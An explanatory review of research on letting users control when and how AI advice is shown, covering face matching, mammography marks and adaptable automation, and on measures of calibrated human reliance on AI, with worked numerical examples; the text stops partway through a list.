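# User control over how AI outputs are presented, and calibrated reliance on AI

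## What users can control, and how calibrated reliance is measured

Many AI systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. For example, a doctor can accept or overrule a suggested diagnosis, and a lender can do the same with a risk rating. Designers usually decide how the advice is presented, but they can also give users some control over what they see of the AI's output and when they see it. Researchers mostly judge such designs by calibrated reliance, which means whether people follow the AI when it is right and reject its advice when it is wrong.

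*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 80 people judged whether pairs of greyscale photographs showed the same man. The task stood in for the photo ID checks that border guards and shop assistants make. An AI model had already labelled each pair a "match" or "mismatch", but participants saw its verdict only if they chose to press a key. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs. Participants knew that it could be wrong, but not how often.

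### What the user controls

The key lets people control whether the verdict appears and, to some extent, when, since the photographs stay on the screen and people can study them before pressing it. An experiment on the key therefore tests both kinds of control together. If people do better or worse with the key than with a verdict that is always visible, the cause could be the option to skip the verdict or the delay before it.

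A designer could also let the person choose how much to see, such as the verdict alone or the verdict with a similarity score. The person might choose the form too, since the same comparison can be given as a word, a percentage or a sentence of explanation. Some products let people make such choices once for all later outputs, as when a chatbot user asks for shorter answers or no caveats from now on. With a standing setting like this, unlike with the key, the person chooses before knowing what the next case looks like.

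What the key reveals also matters. In another experiment, Kokje and colleagues kept the AI's verdict always visible and let participants press the key to see a similarity score instead. The verdict is AI advice because it answers the question, while the score is checking information, which helps a person judge an answer they already have. Explanations, confidence scores, links to sources and second opinions are also checking information. People seem to open the two for different reasons, since participants followed the AI more than usual on pairs where they had opened the verdict and less than usual where they had opened the score. So we can't assume that evidence about hiding advice also applies to hiding explanations.

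Neither kind of control changes the AI's decision. The model in these experiments called any pair with a similarity score above 60% a match. If a user could raise that threshold to 80%, some "matches" would become "mismatches". This is a much stronger power than choosing what to look at, and researchers know less about it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, lists people's ability to contest or change the AI's advice as under-explored.

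### Reliance and trust

Reliance means acting on what an AI system says. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, stress that it is a behaviour, which an experimenter can observe directly. Trust, by contrast, is an attitude. The two often go together, but a customer may distrust a bank's adviser and still take the advice because nothing better is on offer, and someone who trusts an adviser in general may still reject a particular suggestion. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, argue that lowering people's trust would make them reject more wrong advice, but also more right advice. People instead need to be able to spot reasons for not relying on the system in a particular case.

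Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Calibrated reliance avoids both. Many papers call it "appropriate reliance", though their definitions vary.

The simplest measure of reliance is the follow rate, the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the AI's. However, a single follow rate is close to useless. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in 66.7% of cases and a person who follows it in 66.7% of cases. The person's accuracy is 100% if they override only the AI's wrong answers, but 33.3% if they override only its right ones. Researchers therefore need separate follow rates for right and wrong AI answers. The difference between the two rates, called discrimination, measures how much more readily a person follows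 right advice than wrong advice.

### Three people with the same accuracy

How often people end up right is not enough to measure calibrated reliance. Suppose a yes/no task has 100 cases and the AI is right in 80 of them.

Ada follows the AI in 90% of the 80 cases where it is right and 60% of the 20 where it is wrong. Following it gives her 72 right answers. She also overrides 8 of the wrong verdicts, and because the task has only two possible answers, each of these overrides gives her another right answer, for a total of 80.

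Ben follows the AI more often, 95% of the time when it is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. He gets 76 right answers from following it and 4 from overriding it, which also makes 80. Cleo always follows the AI, so she gets 80 too.

All three are 80% accurate, yet their discrimination is 30 points for Ada, 15 for Ben and zero for Cleo. A fourth person could catch all 20 of the AI's errors, reject a quarter of its right answers, and score 80 again with a discrimination of 75 points. In general, if *a* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, *h* the follow rate for right answers and *f* the follow rate for wrong ones,

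accuracy = *a* × *h* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *f*).

When *a* is 80%, a one-point drop in *h* lowers accuracy as much as a four-point drop in *f* raises it. In the face-matching task, where *a* is 92.5%, it takes a drop of about twelve points in *f* to offset a one-point drop in *h*. A design that makes people more sceptical of all AI outputs will therefore tend to lower accuracy when the AI is good, even if it removes a lot of over-reliance.

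The differences between the three matter once the AI's accuracy changes. If it drops to 60% and their follow rates stay the same, Ada is right in 70% of cases, Ben in 65% and Cleo in 60%. If it instead rises to 95%, the order reverses, with Cleo at 95%, Ben at about 91% and Ada at 87.5%. More discrimination therefore doesn't always improve results. Ada has some ability to tell good advice from bad, but with a very accurate AI she would do better to override it less often.

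*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses similar arithmetic to argue more generally that measuring only accuracy or only reliance can mislead. A new interface can raise accuracy just because people follow the AI more often, which a researcher measuring only accuracy would mistake for better judgement. Measuring only reliance can mislead because people who follow the AI too much or too little can still be more accurate than the AI if they override it mostly when it is wrong.

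### Adding the person's own first answer

If Ada's final answer matches the AI's, it counts toward the follow rate whether the AI persuaded her or she already agreed. To distinguish these cases, researchers borrowed a procedure called the judge-advisor system from older work on human advice. The participant answers alone, sees the advice, then gives a final answer.

For numerical answers the usual measure is weight of advice:

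weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|.

If someone guesses that a flat costs 200,000, the AI estimates 300,000 and the person settles on 250,000, the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the person adopted it completely. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first answer. It also records only how far the person moved towards the advice, so someone who moves halfway towards a terrible estimate gets the same 0.5.

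For tasks with a fixed set of answers, Schemmer and colleagues built a pair of measures that do take correctness into account. First answer, advice and final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. They drop the four in which the first answer and the advice are both right or both wrong, since there the AI merely confirms the person. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which uses the same measures, gives the same reason: nobody can infer reliance from a case where the two already agreed. Two ratios cover the rest:

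- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept their answer.

Suppose that Ada, Ben and Cleo all give the same first answers, which are right in 70 of the 100 cases. The AI is right in 60 of those 70 cases and in 20 of the other 30. Suppose also that none of them changes an answer that the AI agrees with. Given her follow rates, Ada then switched to the AI's answer in 12 of the 20 cases where only the AI was right, so her relative AI reliance is 60%. She kept her own answer in 8 of the 10 cases where only she was right, so her relative self-reliance is 80%. The same two measures are 80% and 40% for Ben, and 100% and 0% for Cleo.

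Another user, Dan, is better at the task. His first answers happen to match the AI's in 72 of the 80 cases where it is right and 12 of the 20 where it is wrong, and he never changes his mind. His follow rates are therefore the same as Ada's, 90% and 60%, although the AI had no influence on him. Only their first answers show the difference between them. Agreement and influence also differed in *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026), which analysed over 15,000 decisions by 330 medical practitioners in four diagnostic settings. Agreement with the AI was as high as 81%, but its influence on the quality of decisions varied a lot between settings, and with MRI scans the clinicians tended to stay anchored to their first judgement.

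Schemmer and colleagues tested their two measures on 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. Without the highlighting, relative AI reliance was 29.59% and relative self-reliance was 71.87%. With it, relative AI reliance was higher, at 38.87%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05), while relative self-reliance was nearly the same, at 69.45%.

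Schemmer and colleagues seem too generous in taking the figure of about 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice and rely on themselves. Testing that requires comparing how often people switched to wrong advice with how often they switched to right advice. Without explanations, people gave up a right answer for a wrong verdict 28% of the time, the other side of the 72% figure, and a wrong answer for a right verdict 30% of the time. These similar rates are what one would expect from people who mostly stick with their first answer and can't tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice. With explanations, the rates are 31% and 39%, which is at least some sign that people could tell the difference.

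The researchers also chose the 16 reviews each participant saw so that the AI was right on half of them, although it was right on 86% of reviews overall. This was reasonable because an accurate AI makes so few errors that relative self-reliance would otherwise be based on only a few cases per person. But when the AI is right half the time, the formula for accuracy reduces to 50% plus half of the discrimination, which gives equal weight to following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. An interface that makes people sceptical will therefore look better in such an experiment than it would with the same AI in ordinary use.

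Schoeffer and colleagues raise two more objections to the procedure. People may stick to a first answer because they have just committed to it, and in many real settings the AI's output is there from the start and nobody gives a first answer. The second objection is a particular problem for research on user control, because making people answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, a known way of making them think. An experimenter who adds a first answer to measure the key's effect therefore adds another intervention. Without a first answer, the experimenter can measure only follow rates.

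### Following too much, or following in the wrong cases

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose separating how often a person sides with the AI from which cases they do so in. The distinction is meant to reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. People working with an AI often do better than they would alone but worse than the AI would alone, which suggests that they follow it too little. Yet when researchers examine the errors, most come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people follow it too much.

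A person's reliance level is the share of cases in which they end up with the AI's answer, counting only cases where it differs from their own. If Ada disagrees with the AI in 30 cases and ends up with its answer in 14 of them, her reliance level is 47%.

The benchmark, *R*, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, Ada's first answer and the AI's answer, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the one more likely to be right. If the cases contain enough information to settle every disagreement, *R* is 90, because Ada and the AI are both wrong in 10 cases. The baseline, *R*₀, is the score from always going with Ada or always going with the AI, whichever is higher. Here it is 80, so combining the two could add at most 10.

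The ideal decision-maker would side with the AI in 20 of the 30 disagreements, a level of 67%. So Ada under-relies. How much does that cost her? Hold the ideal to her level of 14, and it would spend all 14 on cases where the AI is right, for a total of 84. Call this *R*ₘ. Ada's actual score, *B*, is 80. Guo and colleagues then split the shortfall:

- reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) / (*R* − *R*₀), which is 6/10 for Ada
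- discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀), which is 4/10 for Ada

The first part is the cost of siding with the AI too rarely or too often. The second is the cost of doing so in the wrong cases. The same calculation for all three gives:

| | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow rate, AI right | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Follow rate, AI wrong | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
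| Relative AI reliance | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Relative self-reliance | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| Reliance level (ideal: 67%) | 47% | 73% | 100% |
| Reliance loss | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Discrimination loss | 40% | 80% | 0% |

Of Ada's 20 errors, 12 were wrong AI verdicts that she accepted, but she would have made 10 of those 12 errors without the AI. Where the AI could have changed her mind, she listened to it too little. Cleo's discrimination loss is zero because she always follows the AI, so she makes no choices between cases and can't choose badly. A low discrimination loss is therefore no evidence of skill unless the reliance loss is also low.

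Guo and colleagues applied this to data from three earlier experiments. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to help because they led to over-reliance. The re-analysis confirmed that people sided with the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from siding with it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would probably not have helped much. In another experiment, on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, participants who answered before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it at once, and a slightly higher discrimination loss. The delay seems to have brought how often people followed the advice closer to the ideal, without making them better at judging when to follow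 it.

The benchmark is generous because the main results assume, like the example above, that the cases contain enough information to settle every disagreement, though a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions. The framework also requires that the person consults the AI's answer before deciding, and someone with a key may not do that.

Hiding the AI's advice lowers the benchmark for what a person could achieve, but hiding information used to check that advice may not. As Guo and colleagues note, an explanation computed from the case and the AI's answer gives the ideal decision-maker no new information. Hiding it therefore leaves the benchmark unchanged. Explanations may still help real people, because they can make information easier to use. A source or a second opinion can also add information that was in neither the case nor the advice.

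### Why opened and unopened cases can't be compared

A further problem with on-demand designs is that people choose when to see the advice, so comparing the cases where they pressed the key with the cases where they did not does not isolate the effect of seeing it.

Say that a person finds 70 of 100 face pairs easy and 30 hard, and opens the verdict only on the hard ones. Alone, they get 90% of the easy pairs right and would get 50% of the hard ones. The verdict lifts the hard ones to 70%. So seeing the advice is worth 20 points wherever they open it. A comparison of opened with unopened cases nevertheless finds 70% against 90%, and the advice appears to do 20 points of harm. The arithmetic is:

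observed difference = effect of seeing + difference that was there anyway
−20 = +20 + (50 − 90)

An experimenter who sees only the −20 can't split it into its parts. Follow rates have the same problem. Kokje and colleagues think that participants opened the verdict when they were undecided and the similarity score when they already doubted the verdict. Undecided people are easier to persuade than doubters, so follow rates would differ between opened and unopened cases even if the information had no effect. Comparing opened cases with cases where the same kind of information was shown by default doesn't solve this, because the default condition also includes cases that participants wouldn't have opened.

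Researchers can avoid this problem by randomising whole conditions. Some people, or some blocks of cases, get the key and others get the default display, and the analysis includes every case in each condition, whether or not anyone pressed the key. Clinical trials likewise count patients who skip their pills. In the face-matching experiments, every participant completed both conditions, and two versions of the experiment swapped the order of the conditions and the face pairs used in each. Kokje and colleagues base their claim that on-demand similarity scores reduced over-reliance on the cases where participants chose to see the scores. The comparison of whole conditions found no significant difference.

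This dilutes the measured effect of the advice. In the example, the person with the key gets 84 pairs right and would get 78 without any advice, so an effect of 20 points on the opened cases shrinks to 6 over the whole condition. If people rarely press the key, even a large benefit will be hard to detect. The effect of wrong advice is even harder to detect, because at 92.5% accuracy, the 80 pairs that each participant saw in a condition included only 6 wrong verdicts. The follow rate over a whole condition also includes cases where the person never saw the verdict but happened to agree with it, so it measures how often the final answers match the AI's, and only part of that agreement is reliance.

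### How researchers measure reliance in practice

Raees and Papangelis started from 729 search results and found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Ten used the traditional count, which treats it as over-reliance whenever a person's final answer matches a wrong AI answer. Ten used the scheme of Schemmer and colleagues. Two used a scheme about technology's dominance over its users, in which switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one is called "beneficial over-reliance".

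These measures give different results for the same behavior. On the traditional count, Ada over-relied on 12 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, or 60%. Under the scheme of Schemmer and colleagues, she did so in 2 of 10 cases, or 20%. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that divides those 2 cases by all 30 disagreements, or 7%. By the standard of Guo and colleagues, she under-relies. Readers should check the denominators before comparing "over-reliance" figures from two papers.

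Accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 of the 22 studies. Thirteen studies reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance. Five reported over-reliance without under-reliance, though one of these also reported relative AI reliance. Omitting under-reliance is a problem because an interface that makes people ignore the AI altogether would show no over-reliance. Twenty studies had people answer before seeing the advice, at least in part, so most of what the field knows about reliance comes from people who had already committed to an answer. Twenty also used lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI.

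Almost all of these tasks have one right answer and one moment of decision. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that conversations with chatbots usually have neither. A reply can be partly right, a user can keep one paragraph and drop the next, and an early suggestion can shape a question the user asks later. It is also unclear whether someone who accepts a chatbot's argument but not its recommendation has relied on it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the AI's text remains in the user's final version, whether people reached their goal, and how often they open the sources. None of these is as simple to score as a yes/no task, and for a question about personal advice there may be no correct answer to compare against.

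## The case for letting users choose

### What the user knows

Designers who hide an AI's advice until the user asks for it assume the user is the better judge of when it is worth seeing. Users often know things about a case that the system doesn't. A loan officer may have read this morning that an applicant's employer is closing, while the risk model has only last year's accounts. Users also know something about their own competence. A radiologist who has seen hundreds of surgical scars can tell she doesn't need help with another one.

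Knowing more about the case isn't by itself a reason to hide the AI's advice, since the loan officer can look at the risk rating and overrule it because of what he has read. In Guo and colleagues' framework, seeing the advice never hurts the ideal decision-maker, who ignores it whenever it is likely to be wrong. The argument for hiding it has to start from how real people fall short of that ideal. They need time to read advice, and they may be unable to disregard it once they have seen it.

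This makes the radiologist's knowledge of her own skill more useful to the argument than the loan officer's news. Suppose she gets 98% of such scars right alone, and the AI gets 90% right. When she sees the AI's verdict, she gets 99% right if the verdict is right and 80% if it is wrong. Over 100 scars, hiding the verdict adds about one error when the AI is right and prevents about two when it is wrong. She benefits without knowing which verdicts are wrong. But she does need to know where she is reliable, and researchers have to test separately whether people know that.

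### A first look without the AI

A person who sees the AI's answer at the start may begin from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. She may also search less carefully for anything the AI hasn't mentioned. If the answer stays hidden until she asks for it, she can form her own view first.

Reaching a judgment before seeing the AI's also makes agreement between the two more informative. If a doctor reaches a diagnosis alone and then finds that the AI has reached the same one, the agreement is some evidence that both are right. If she saw the AI's diagnosis first, she may agree only because she saw it.

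However, users can also anchor on their own first impression, as clinicians reading MRI scans seem to have done in the analysis by Campagner and colleagues. If the AI is right more often than they are, this is worse on average than anchoring on its advice. Hiding the advice until the user presses a key also doesn't guarantee a first look, since an impatient user can press it at once. A designer who wants to guarantee one needs cognitive forcing, such as a delay, which takes away some of the user's choice.

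### Resistance to advice nobody asked for

Advice can also push people in the opposite direction. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who feel that someone is restricting their freedom become motivated to restore it, a state he called reactance. His example was a man who often plays golf on Sundays but loses interest once his wife tells him he has to.

*Reactance to Recommendations* (Fitzsimons and Lehmann, 2004) tested for the same reaction to product advice. 130 students saw the taste ratings and calorie counts of four granola bars, two of which were clearly better than the others. They then read a recommendation for or against one of the bars, either from a health magazine or from a shopper in a taste test. When the magazine recommended one of the good bars, 70.6% of students chose it. When the magazine recommended against the same bar, 92.9% chose it. The shopper's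 advice made almost no difference: 60.0% chose the bar when the shopper recommended it, and 58.8% when the shopper recommended against it. These percentages come from groups of only about 16 students each, but three more experiments produced a similar pattern.

In one of them, 95.0% of students who expected to receive the bar they picked chose the one the magazine had advised against, compared with 44.4% of those who expected a random bar. In the other two, on granola bars and cars, students also filled in a questionnaire about how much they resent rules and restrictions. Among those who scored high, 79.3% (granola bars) and 92.0% (cars) chose the option the magazine had advised against, compared with 35.7% and about half of the other students. The granola bar advice worked on these less resentful students, 62.5% of whom chose the bar when the magazine recommended it. More recently, *Pushing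 Reactance Theory* (Zhou, Li and Dillard, 2025) found strong support for Brehm's account of the process in an online experiment on advice with 955 people.

If users react to an AI in this way, showing correct advice by default could cause under-reliance. But the tasks in Fitzsimons and Lehmann's experiments had no right answer. They also never compared unsolicited advice with requested advice, so we can't tell from their experiments whether asking for advice removes the resistance.

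This argument also partly conflicts with the one for a first look. The students had all compared the options before they read the advice, and Fitzsimons and Lehmann suggest that advice might feel less intrusive if it arrived before or while people formed an opinion. So a first look may protect people from anchoring but also make them more likely to resist the advice. People may not resist advice they have invited, but that still needs a test.

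### Who should set the level of help?

The questionnaire results fit a more general argument that users should have a choice because people differ in what helps them. This argument has a long history in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. Designers have traditionally fixed in advance how much of a task the machine does. *What to Automate* (2013) contrasts this with adaptable automation, in which the operator can change the level of automation at any time, as a pilot can with an autopilot. Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018) argue in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals* that designs that account for differences between operators could increase trust and acceptance.

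The main alternative is adaptive automation, in which the system changes the level of automation itself, for instance when the operator's performance drops. Both approaches involve more than a choice about display, because a higher level can mean that the machine acts and the person only supervises. But they raise the same question of whether the person or the system is better at judging when the person needs help.

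Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, tested both in a simulation of a pilot's work. Students used a joystick to keep a moving target in line while also holding the levels of two tanks steady and watching for system failures. In the adaptable version, they could press the space bar to hand the joystick task to the computer for ten seconds. In the adaptive version, the computer took over or handed back the task based on electrical signals from the student's brain, which the researchers used to measure engagement. Each student who controlled these changes, by hand or by brain signal, was paired with another whose joystick task changed hands at the same times but who had no control over when.

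Comparing the students who pressed the space bar with their partners is a good test because both groups got identical help. The students who pressed it had a larger average error on the tanks than their partners (183 against 128) and reported a higher workload (73.5 against 60.5). Bailey and colleagues think that deciding when to ask for help gave these students a fourth task. Workload was about 20% lower with the adaptive version than with the space bar, although performance did not differ significantly.

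This is a drawback of control, at least for busy people. But students whose own brain signals set the switches performed no better than partners who received a schedule made for someone else, so the result doesn't show that the system detected when students needed help.

*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes similar experiments for the US Air Force, in which people supervised several simulated drones. In one, the level of automation on an image-analysis task changed with the operator's performance for half the participants and on a timer for the other half. The two groups performed about equally well. Another experiment compared performance-based changes with letting operators set the level themselves. Operators who set it themselves were slightly better at noticing changes elsewhere on the screen and slightly slower at analysing images. Ruff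 and Calhoun suggest that setting the level kept people alert but took time.

In that last experiment, the more extraverted operators tended to pick the highest level, at which the automation acted unless they vetoed it, while others picked a level at which it waited for their consent. This shows that their preferences differed, but not that each group chose what was best for it.

Operators also seem to use their freedom less than the argument for it suggests. *How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017) pools five experiments in which 154 operators could choose from up to six levels of automation. About 95% had a favourite, which they used more than half the time. Most rarely switched, treating the level almost as a standing setting rather than choosing it case by case. They also strongly preferred the middle levels. If nearly everyone settles in the middle of the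 range, a designer could give them most of what they want by fixing the level there.

Of these experiments, the closest to a choice about display is *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025). Participants chose the best uncrewed vehicle for a mission with the help of automated advice that was sometimes wrong. When they could choose how much of the automation's reasoning to see when checking the advice, they asked for more on 41% of missions, mostly those they found difficult. This seems a sensible way to use the option, but their decisions were no more accurate than when the amount was fixed.

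None of these experiments shows a clear performance advantage for either the operator's choice or the system's. The lack of a clear advantage for the system weakens the claim that software can tell when a person needs help. The operators were handling several tasks under time pressure, and a doctor studying one image at her own pace may find it much easier to ask for help.

### Mammogram marks on request

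Some of the earliest evidence in favour of user control comes from breast cancer screening. For decades, radiologists have used software that marks suspicious regions on mammograms. Traditionally, the radiologist reads the images first, and the software then shows its marks in case she has overlooked something. Many radiologists found the marks for masses unhelpful because so many were false alarms.

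In *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, Samulski, Hupse and colleagues (2010) hid the software's marks on mammograms until a reader clicked on a region she wondered about. If the software had marked that region, it showed an outline and a score for how likely the region was to be malignant. Marks elsewhere stayed hidden. The marks are AI advice, but here a reader used them to check a suspicion she already had.

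Nine readers reviewed 120 cases with and without the software. Forty of the cases contained a cancer that the original screening had missed. At false-alarm rates below 10%, the readers found an average of 25.1% of the cancers without the software and 34.8% when they could request its marks (p = 0.012). They took about 85 seconds per case with or without it.

Most of the gain came from the five readers who weren't radiologists. They rose from 25.2% to 39.2%, while the four radiologists rose from 24.9% to 29.3%. Samulski and colleagues also calculated that using a fixed formula to average each radiologist's unaided ratings with the software's scores would have taken the radiologists to 32.7%, a little higher than they got by using the marks themselves. If they had known when to rely on the software and when to ignore it, they should have beaten a formula that treats every case alike. Four radiologists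 are too few to settle this, but the result doesn't support the argument from private knowledge.

The experiment had no condition with automatic prompts, so it could show only that marks on request were better than no marks. *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, 2013) compared marks on request with automatic prompts. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 cases twice, once with each. Their score, roughly the share of cancers they located correctly, averaged over false-alarm rates up to 20%, was 0.57 unaided and 0.62 with marks on request. Automatic prompts did not change the unaided score.

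This is encouraging for user control, but less conclusive than it looks. The significant result (p = .009) compares marks on request with unaided reading, not with prompts. AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* also reports that the marks on request came with a suspiciousness score and the prompts did not, so the score, rather than user control, may account for some of the advantage.

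Hupse and her colleagues, quoted in Health Imaging's *Asking for help*, give a plausible explanation for the advantage. Most radiologists clicked on only a few regions that interested them, so they saw fewer false marks. A first look without the software can't explain the advantage, because the readers with prompts also had one and recorded their findings before the prompts appeared. The benefit varied a lot between readers, and those with more experience gained little or nothing.

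### What current AI changes

The software in these experiments is old. Hupse and colleagues used cases from 2003 to 2008 and an algorithm trained on digitised film. In the earlier experiment, 546 of the 587 available marks were false, so hiding most of them was bound to look attractive.

The case for user choice is weaker with current AI because its default prompts can help. *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. Their overall accuracy was higher with AI support than without it, although sensitivity (the share of cancers found) and specificity (the share of healthy women cleared) did not clearly change when measured separately.

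Wrong AI suggestions can still make experienced readers much less accurate. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpreted 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, the same cases with a commercial AI system. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy cases in which it had raised a false alarm. On the cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at slightly fewer points per second on these images.

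On the false alarms, however, the readers' specificity improved from 21% to 39% with the AI. One possible reason is that low suspicion scores reassured them. In an example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI put three prompts on a normal mammogram but gave them suspicion scores of only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on that mammogram unaided, and only two did so with the AI.

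The harm came from missing prompts. When the AI's marks appear by default, their absence also acts as advice, whether or not the reader wants it. If marks appear only on request, their absence before she clicks doesn't indicate what the AI found. This seems a better argument for user control than the one about false prompts, but Taib and colleagues did not test an on-demand display. The protection would also be incomplete, because a reader who clicks on a real tumour and gets no mark may still dismiss it.

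The results may also simply reflect readers becoming generally less willing to call patients back in the second round, when everyone used the AI. That change would have led them to miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) notes other limitations, including the readers' limited experience with AI and the use of a single vendor's system. Still, Imaging Technology News (2023) covered an earlier study with a similar finding, in which wrong AI advice impaired mammogram readers at every level of expertise.

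### When leaving advice unopened pays

Hiding advice until users ask for it keeps some users from being misled by wrong advice, but others miss advice that would have corrected their mistakes. It works better than showing advice by default only if it prevents more errors than it causes.

Suppose that an AI is right in 90% of cases. Without advice, people are right in 80% of the cases where the AI is right and in 60% of those where it is wrong. With the advice on the screen, these figures become 95% and 30%. So right advice adds 15 points and wrong advice takes away 30. Out of 100 cases, people then give this many right answers:

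| | AI right (90 cases) | AI wrong (10 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 72.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 |
| Advice always shown | 85.5 | 3.0 | 88.5 |
| Half of all advice left unopened | 78.75 | 4.5 | 83.25 |
| 5% of right and 50% of wrong advice left unopened | 84.8 | 4.5 | 89.3 |

People who leave half of all advice unopened, regardless of whether it is right, lose 5.25 points compared with the default display. People who leave half of the wrong advice unopened but only 5% of the right advice gain about 0.8 points. The most anyone could gain, by opening all the right advice and none of the wrong, is 3 points, much less than the 10.5 points someone would lose by never opening any.

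In general, let *a* again be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *r* and *w* the shares of right and wrong advice that people leave unopened, *g* the accuracy that right advice adds and *d* the accuracy that wrong advice takes away. On-demand advice is better if

(1 − *a*) × *w* × *d* > *a* × *r* × *g*.

With the numbers above, *w* has to be more than 4.5 times *r*. Users have to be more selective as the AI gets more accurate. If it were right in 95% of cases and nothing else changed, *w* would have to be more than 9.5 times *r*.

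The mammography readers in the experiment by Samulski and colleagues give some idea of how selective people are. They left 50% of the false marks and 19% of the true ones unopened, a ratio of about 2.6. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 12%, but this excludes unopened marks on tumours that the reader reported anyway.) With the 90% accurate AI of the example, readers like these would lose about one point if they had a choice. With software whose marks were 93% false, the same behaviour could easily help them. The comparison is rough because a mark covers one region and not a whole case, and a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary recall.

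The formula assumes that *g* and *d* are the same in every case, which doesn't hold for the radiologist with the scars. Right advice would have added very little in the cases she left unopened, so she could gain even if she were no more likely to skip wrong advice than right advice.

The calculation also assumes that advice has the same effect whether people open it or see it by default, which may well be false. People who ask for advice might be more inclined to accept it. If their accuracy after opening wrong advice were 10% instead of 30%, they would lose one point, more than the 0.8 points they gained by being selective. But they might also read the advice more carefully. If this raised their accuracy after opening right advice from 95% to 96%, the gain would roughly double.

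## The case for letting the designer or the system decide

On-demand advice helps only if users are good at choosing when to look at it, and critics of user control doubt that they are. They argue that people avoid mental effort, can't tell in the middle of a case that they need help, and like displays that mislead them, so the designer or the system should set the display.

The designer could set a fixed rule, such as making every user wait ten seconds before accepting a suggestion. The system could also decide case by case, for instance by showing its advice only when it disagrees with the user's own answer.

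### Why users might choose badly

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, start from a common distinction in psychology between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate reasoning. Checking an AI's suggestions takes slow reasoning, which people tend to avoid. Instead they form a general impression of how good the AI is and follow or ignore it on that basis. An explanation can then raise their trust whatever its content. People who aren't checking the suggestions have little reason to ask for information that would help them check.

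Users may also dislike the displays that help them. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which students learned more from demanding classes but preferred easier ones, and thought the easier ones had taught them more. A user who judges displays the same way would switch off the most useful one.

A persuasive wrong suggestion can also feel much like a right one. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about planning meals with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, people gave up 94 of their 203 right answers (46%), and when it was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers (42%). The AI may have erred on harder questions, but people seem to have changed their minds about as readily after wrong suggestions as after right ones.

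Users can't reliably detect their mistakes from how confident they feel, either. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked people how sure they were before and after seeing a chatbot's advice on logic questions. Their confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than when they had chosen correctly. Someone who has just become surer of a mistake is unlikely to ask for a second opinion.

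### Making people think first

One response to these problems is cognitive forcing, which comes from medicine and includes checklists, pauses before a diagnosis, and asking a doctor to rule out an alternative. Buçinca and colleagues tested whether it also works with AI advice.

Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then picked a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour from another list. The researchers simulated an AI that identified the main carbohydrate source in 75% of meals. In the rest, it suggested replacing an ingredient that was already low in carbohydrate.

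Some participants had no AI. Others saw its suggestion at once with an explanation, and in one version also a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Three further designs used forcing:

- On demand: the suggestion and explanation stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button.
- Answer first: participants gave their own answer, then saw the suggestion and could change their mind.
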